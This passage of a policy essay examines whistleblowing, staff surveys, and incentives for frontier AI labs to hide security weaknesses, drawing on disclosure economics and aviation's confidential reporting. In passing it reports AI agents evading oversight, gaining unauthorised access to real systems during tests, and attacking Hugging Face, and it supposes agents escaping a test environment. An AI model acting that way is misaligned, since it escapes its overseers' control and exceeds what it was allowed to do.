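Labenz's case fits this explanation well. He consulted his friends because OpenAI would not answer his questions about its safeguard plans. When ChatGPT came out a few weeks after his removal, he concluded that the company had better safeguards than it had been willing to tell him about. He now thinks that confidential outside advice might have kept him on good terms with OpenAI, although the company might still have removed him for going over people's heads.

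Different witnesses' accounts can come from the same source. Aschenbrenner and Saunders, for example, may have relied on the same colleagues. Newspaper reports that all repeat one former employee's account are likewise evidence from only one witness.

### What surveys of staff have found

A survey can reach people whose cases never became public, if the right people answer it. AIWI has run the most relevant one. Koch explained in August 2025 that his group had sent a separate link for each AI company through its own network and directly to individuals, and had then added a public call for responses. The survey collected no names. On The Cognitive Revolution, he gave these results without saying how many people had answered:

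- About half had low confidence in their ability to judge whether a concern was serious.
- All of them had little or no confidence that the government would understand a concern or act on it.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- Some 55% worked at a company that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know the policy existed.

Koch also said that staff at one company, which he would not name, were unsure whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board. That uncertainty matters, given what Aschenbrenner says happened when he took one to the board.

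These people answered a whistleblowing group's survey, and many heard of it through that group's contacts, so they were probably more worried than their colleagues. A result of 100% is also less certain than it sounds. If 20 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about one in seven of their colleagues could still disagree, and AIWI's respondents were not a random sample. The finding that staff did not know their own company's policy is more reliable. People interested enough to answer such a survey should be more likely than others to have heard of the policy, so the true share of staff who don't know it may be even higher.

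AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To screen out impostors, AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer and checks responses for inconsistencies. AIWI had not published the results by June 2026. They will not show which lab treats its staff worst, because respondents don't have to name their employer and AIWI says it does not compare or rank companies.

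A more striking number comes from a survey that Movchan Agency published on its own blog in October 2026. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% a fear of losing equity. The 82% figure is weak evidence about people who know of a security flaw at a frontier lab, because the survey covered a much wider group of AI workers and its question included doubts about a product's capability or accuracy, such as a chatbot getting dates wrong, as well as its safety.

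None of these surveys measured how often labs punish people who do speak up, and Koch said there was very little data on it. He relies largely on organisations that help whistleblowers, which hear from people who believe they have suffered. Research on other industries has a similar bias because it often starts from lists of notable cases. Individual cases can still show how badly things may turn out even for someone who wins. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, according to AIWI, but has not found work since.

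A better study would follow everyone who reported a concern through a lab's internal channel in a given year and compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues who reported nothing. The labs hold these records. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which compares six companies, found that none of them publishes results from its whistleblowing system, such as how many reports it received or how many people complained of retaliation afterwards.

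### Why most of the known cases come from OpenAI

Nine of the fourteen cases in the table involve OpenAI. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI treats critics worse than other labs do, and its exit agreements support this. Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement terms, but it never tied them to equity that people had already earned.

Outsiders have also been able to learn more about OpenAI than about other labs. It is the best-known AI company, so reporters scrutinise it most. Its 2023 board crisis left former insiders with grievances, and some of them testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit. After the exit agreements became public, OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it, so they could speak more freely than people who had left less prominent companies under similar terms. Lifting such restrictions can make a lab look worse because more criticism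 becomes public.

AIWI's lists show a different distribution across companies. OpenAI accounts for six of its sixteen anonymous cases, but xAI, a younger company, accounts for five. Of its six named cases, one (Kokotajlo's) comes from OpenAI and two come from Google. AIWI's counts, like the table's, depend on which cases were included.

Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He then testified voluntarily to the New York City Council on 5 October. He said the companies "run on a startup mindset" of breaking things and fixing them later, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026).

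Coxon's main warning was that people might lose control of AI. He came closest to raising a security concern when he told the council that AI now writes most of the labs' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *More likely than not that humanity loses control*). Unchecked code can contain flaws that an intruder could use, but he is not known to have reported a particular flaw to Anthropic.

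Anthropic is not known to have punished him, but it had little opportunity because he announced his resignation and his criticism together. Two current employees publicly agreed with him, which is slightly better evidence of tolerance because they still had jobs to lose. But hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower development without any known punishment, so this hardly distinguishes the two companies. A useful test would be an Anthropic employee who reported a specific security weakness and pressed the point after a manager said no, but no such case is public. Anthropic may handle these reports well, or its staff may not talk about them.

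Turner told the New York council that he had sent Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for the Pentagon deal. He said Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Kanchwala's *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience* says about 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the agreement. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian newspaper, reports that Josh Engels, another safety researcher at the lab, left in September over the risks of advanced AI. Both men resigned, and neither case was about a security report. The wider company pushed out the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020, after executives blocked a paper that her manager had approved.

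The accounts of xAI that AIWI summarises are mostly about safety. They describe a safety organisation of two or three people for most of 2025, and internal concerns about child sexual abuse material that the company did not act on. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, also did not attend the New York hearing despite a subpoena, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent staff. This suggests that the company resists outside questions, but it is not evidence of how managers respond to an engineer who finds a hole in the access controls.

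Almost nothing is public about how Chinese labs have treated staff who raised security concerns. In 2025 a self-described Huawei employee posted an anonymous account, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative summarised in English, alleging that one of the company's teams had repeatedly passed off rival developers' trained models as its own work. The complaint was about honesty and credit, not the protection of Huawei's own models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that the Chinese lab Z.ai preferred not to answer when the institute asked about its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI pointed to its published policy, while xAI and Anthropic each said they had one that was not public. Chinese labs may have had fewer disputes over security concerns, but it is at least as likely that their staff have fewer safe ways to make one public, and that English-speaking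 reporters miss some of those that do come out.

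## Why a lab might not report its own security weaknesses

A lab's own records could show how many security warnings its managers received, how they responded and who can copy its models, but outsiders see only what the lab chooses to publish. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found sections on protecting model weights in eleven companies' published policies, but outsiders can check very little of what labs write.

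### What an outsider can check

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on how the company protects the model's checkpoints (saved copies of its weights), which says OpenAI increased their security "using encryption and enhanced access controls". Encryption protects a checkpoint if someone steals the disk it is stored on, but not from an engineer who has the key for their job. An outsider can't tell from this sentence how many employees can decrypt a checkpoint, or what the controls were like before.

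In May 2025, Anthropic announced that two people must authorise access to the weights of its most capable models. This rule is specific enough to test. If an employee managed to copy the weights without a second person's approval, that would show the rule wasn't being enforced. But only people inside the company could attempt this, and Anthropic's outside evaluators have mostly studied other things.

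Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports. The February 2026 edition has an appendix on weight security, directly after one that Anthropic redacted completely. The August edition also covers weight security and lists incidents, according to a security blogger's reading of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic lets its technical staff and some external reviewers read the full version, and asks reviewers to comment on the redactions. This is a safeguard because many people could object if a redaction hid something merely embarrassing, although most of them work for Anthropic.

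The policy behind these reports has also become harder to break. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the governance institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic now treats RAND's security level 4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, reasoning that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. The paper adds that the company did not lower any existing protection. Still, employees can report a broken promise under California's law, and a company that doesn't follow a recommendation hasn't broken a promise.

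Independent grades do not reveal the security weaknesses that labs leave unreported. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. In July 2026 Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. None of these grades is for security. The institute says it cannot assess how well companies protect model weights because they rarely disclose this, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

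Others have guessed how secure the labs are, and their guesses differ. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which assesses an earlier generation of models, accepts Google DeepMind's claim to have reached RAND's security level 2 and puts OpenAI slightly above it. It calls xAI's claim to be secure against motivated thieves who lack state backing "very implausible". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. Labs may have improved between the two assessments, but the disagreement matters because protection against a lab's own staff is part of what separates level 3 from level 2.

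*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights. But outsiders would learn nothing about a lab's contractors from a security level that describes only the lab's own systems.

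### Why silence should expose a weak lab

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known economic argument that companies should disclose more than this even when no law requires it. The argument assumes that outsiders know the company has the information and that the company can prove what it says at no cost.

Suppose that every lab's security is graded strong, middling or weak, and that the three grades are equally common. If they knew a lab's grade, outsiders would give a strong lab 90 points of trust, a middling lab 60 and a weak lab 30 (these numbers are invented). Each lab wants as much trust as it can get.

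1. If every lab stays silent, outsiders give each one the average, 60. Strong labs deserve 90, so they publish their grades.
2. Outsiders now know that a silent lab is middling or weak, and give it 45. Middling labs deserve 60, so they publish too.
3. Only weak labs are still silent. Outsiders work this out and give them 30, so silence gains them nothing.

Economists call this unravelling. It fails if outsiders can't tell whether a company knows anything, a possibility Dye (1985) added to the theory in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Although a lab can prove that it has a good grade, it can't easily prove that it has no grade. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with bad enough news can then stay silent and be mistaken for sellers who have no news.

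A lab with weak security can look more secure by not publishing its assessment. In a hypothetical group of 60 labs, 30 have had their security assessed, and ten of those are strong, ten middling and ten weak. The weak labs score 30 points. The other 30 labs have no assessment to publish, but would score 60 on average. If only the strong and middling labs publish, outsiders can't tell the ten weak labs from the 30 unassessed ones, so they give all 40 the group's average score of 52.5. Each weak lab is then rated 22.5 points above its true score.

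Publishing can also do harm in itself. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* analyses information whose release makes a company less valuable. If the evidence for a grade helps attackers, a lab that publishes it might lose ten points as a result. A middling lab would then end up with 50 points if it published and 54 if it stayed silent, so it would stay silent too.

| Labs with a grade | Cost of publishing | Who publishes | Trust in a silent lab |
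|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | Strong and middling; weak labs gain nothing by hiding | 30 |
| 90% | None | Strong and middling | 37.5 |
| Half | None | Strong and middling | 52.5 |
| Half | 10 points | Strong only | 54 |

A frontier lab employs a security team, so it can hardly claim to know nothing about its general level of security. It can more plausibly claim not to know about a particular incident, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent lab is unaware of the incident or withholding it. OpenAI, for example, at first said nothing about either the attack on Hugging Face or the German wiki. It had not yet discovered the attack, according to Fortune (2026), but it knew about the wiki.

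A lab with weak security can claim "enhanced access controls" as easily as one with strong security, so outsiders can't use the phrase to tell them apart. Even if outsiders could tell which labs were secure, they would have to care enough to act on it. Most customers choose a model for its price and abilities, and the theft of its weights might hurt them no more than it hurts anyone else.

Labs can also disclose a risk in general terms while withholding a specific example of it. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* accuses OpenAI of announcing that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight while withholding what it knew about the wiki. A general admission carries little risk for a company because it gives regulators no incident to investigate and nobody a reason to sue.

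### What listed companies do after a cyberattack

Dye's theory predicts that companies will hide their worst news and publish milder news. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne tested this on 276 cyberattacks on US listed companies between 2010 and 2015, and summarised their results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before an outsider discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases it knew about the attack for at least two days but said nothing until an outsider found out. The companies treated the other 86 attacks as immaterial.

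In the month after the news, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% when the company had disclosed the attack and 3.56% when it had hidden it. The researchers used these figures to estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose. In Dye's model, the answer is the largest loss that managers will disclose, divided by the average loss that they hide. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that largest loss, then the largest is twice the average:

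*2 × 0.72% ÷ 3.56% ≈ 40%*

Managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. If the losses are spread unevenly, the figure could be as low as 20%.

The hidden attacks were probably worse than the disclosed ones, but not five times worse. Some of the fall in price may have been investors' reaction to the concealment itself. The hidden attacks scored 4.9 on a separate ten-point index based on the kind and number of records stolen, and the disclosed ones scored 4.3, a small and statistically weak difference. The study also could not include hidden attacks that nobody discovered.

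Labs may have even less reason to disclose than these companies did. Customers whose card numbers were stolen exposed some of the attacks in the study, and hackers exposed others by publishing what they took. A foreign intelligence service that copies a model has no reason to publish it, and the lab's customers would not notice the theft. The theory predicts that a lab will rarely admit a theft if outsiders rarely suspect one.

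Clear legal duties seem to make companies less likely to hide attacks. Companies incorporated in states that required them to notify the attorney general of certain breaches hid 12% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere, although the first figure comes from only 51 attacks. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on an undisclosed attack where state law clearly required them to report it, but were inclined to trade where the duty depended more on their own judgement. California's SB 53 and the EU code both leave the first judgement about an AI incident to the lab.

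### Whether internal reports reduce later harm

A lab can disclose only the weaknesses it knows about, and it often learns of them from its staff. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the largest study of internal reporting, analysed nearly two million reports from over 1,000 listed US companies. The records came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems.

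Companies where more employees used the internal whistleblowing system, reports were more detailed and managers followed up more often had fewer lawsuits against them, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. These companies also paid less to settle lawsuits and were more profitable, according to a JD Supra account of an interview with Welch.

The link between more internal reports and fewer lawsuits doesn't prove that the reports prevented harm. A well-run company may have both staff who speak up and few lawsuits. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the damage from a stolen model, because the theft might never reach a court. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a large number of reports as a bad sign. If labs had to publish how many security concerns their staff raised, the highest count might come from the lab that staff trusted most.

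A reporting system can also do harm if no one acts on the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as the paper says it usually is in practice. The paper warns that such a system might make a company look compliant when misconduct is common. An anonymous hotline at an AI lab deserves some credit, but much less than evidence that managers fixed the problems people reported.

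### The case for trusting labs more

A lab's commercial interest in preventing theft is a good reason to expect it to fix the weaknesses it finds, within the limits of what it is willing to spend. But that interest gives the lab no reason to tell anyone about the weaknesses, and it gives the lab a reason to keep quiet about a theft that nobody else has noticed.

Labs have also published failures they could have hidden, and Anthropic has the best record of doing so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents the company had announced on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Its August risk report disclosed that contractors' chats had run for eleven months without the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons (TNW, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats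 with its bioweapon filters off*). The report also disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that some of what Anthropic disclosed was alarming, and that the company did not have to disclose it. He came away thinking somewhat better of Anthropic, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Under the theory, a company that hides its worst failures would still publish some milder ones, which is a reason for his caution.

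"Unprompted" is also not quite accurate for the three incidents, which Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's agents had made the news. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked what period those runs covered and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no other incidents. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

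A lab's account of its failures can include reassurance that is hard to check. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says, based on its own retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Even if that is right, the agents that carried out the attack were running without those safeguards.

The best argument for silence is that publishing a weakness helps attackers. That argument hardly applies to a repaired flaw or to the date of a past breach, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is silent out of prudence or embarrassment.

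### Confidential reports and the example of aviation

A lab that cannot safely tell the public about a weakness can still tell a regulator. Labs also warn each other. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to Congress by the head of the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum, describes a system through which six member companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about threats. This helps against attackers they have in common, but the members decide what to share, and none can force another to fix a weakness.

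Aviation shows how much more a confidential system can do. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake and told their company. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes the lessons. If the FAA learns of the same mistake from another source, it generally does not fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.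 A separate FAA programme lets airlines report their own violations, usually without a fine if they correct the cause.

A similar scheme for labs would remove two of the reasons for silence, since attackers could not read a confidential report and the lab would not expect a fine. The scheme could also warn other labs. For example, if an engineer reported that agents had found a way out of one lab's test environment, another lab might avoid the same failure.

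Some features of aviation's reporting scheme would be hard to copy. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but there are so few frontier labs that a competitor could often guess which one had sent a report. A collection of unrepaired flaws from all of them would also be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. And labs accept many of these weaknesses knowingly, whereas a pilot who misreads an altitude has made a mistake. William Saunders told the Senate that OpenAI had been reluctant to slow its researchers down. If the scheme forgave executives who knowingly accept a weakness for the sake of speed, a lab could report the same weakness every year and never fix it.

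Aviation's voluntary reports also work alongside compulsory investigations. When an airliner crashes, investigators can find out whether the airline had ignored a warning. The theft of a model can go unnoticed, so it may never be investigated. A lab could therefore stay out of a voluntary scheme, or avoid looking for weaknesses that it would have to report.

A regulator could address this by requiring every lab to have an outside firm assess its security each year and to submit the result. A lab could then no longer hide its grade by appearing not to have been assessed. The regulator could publish the grades and keep the details confidential, but a hostile state could use the grades to choose which lab to attack first.
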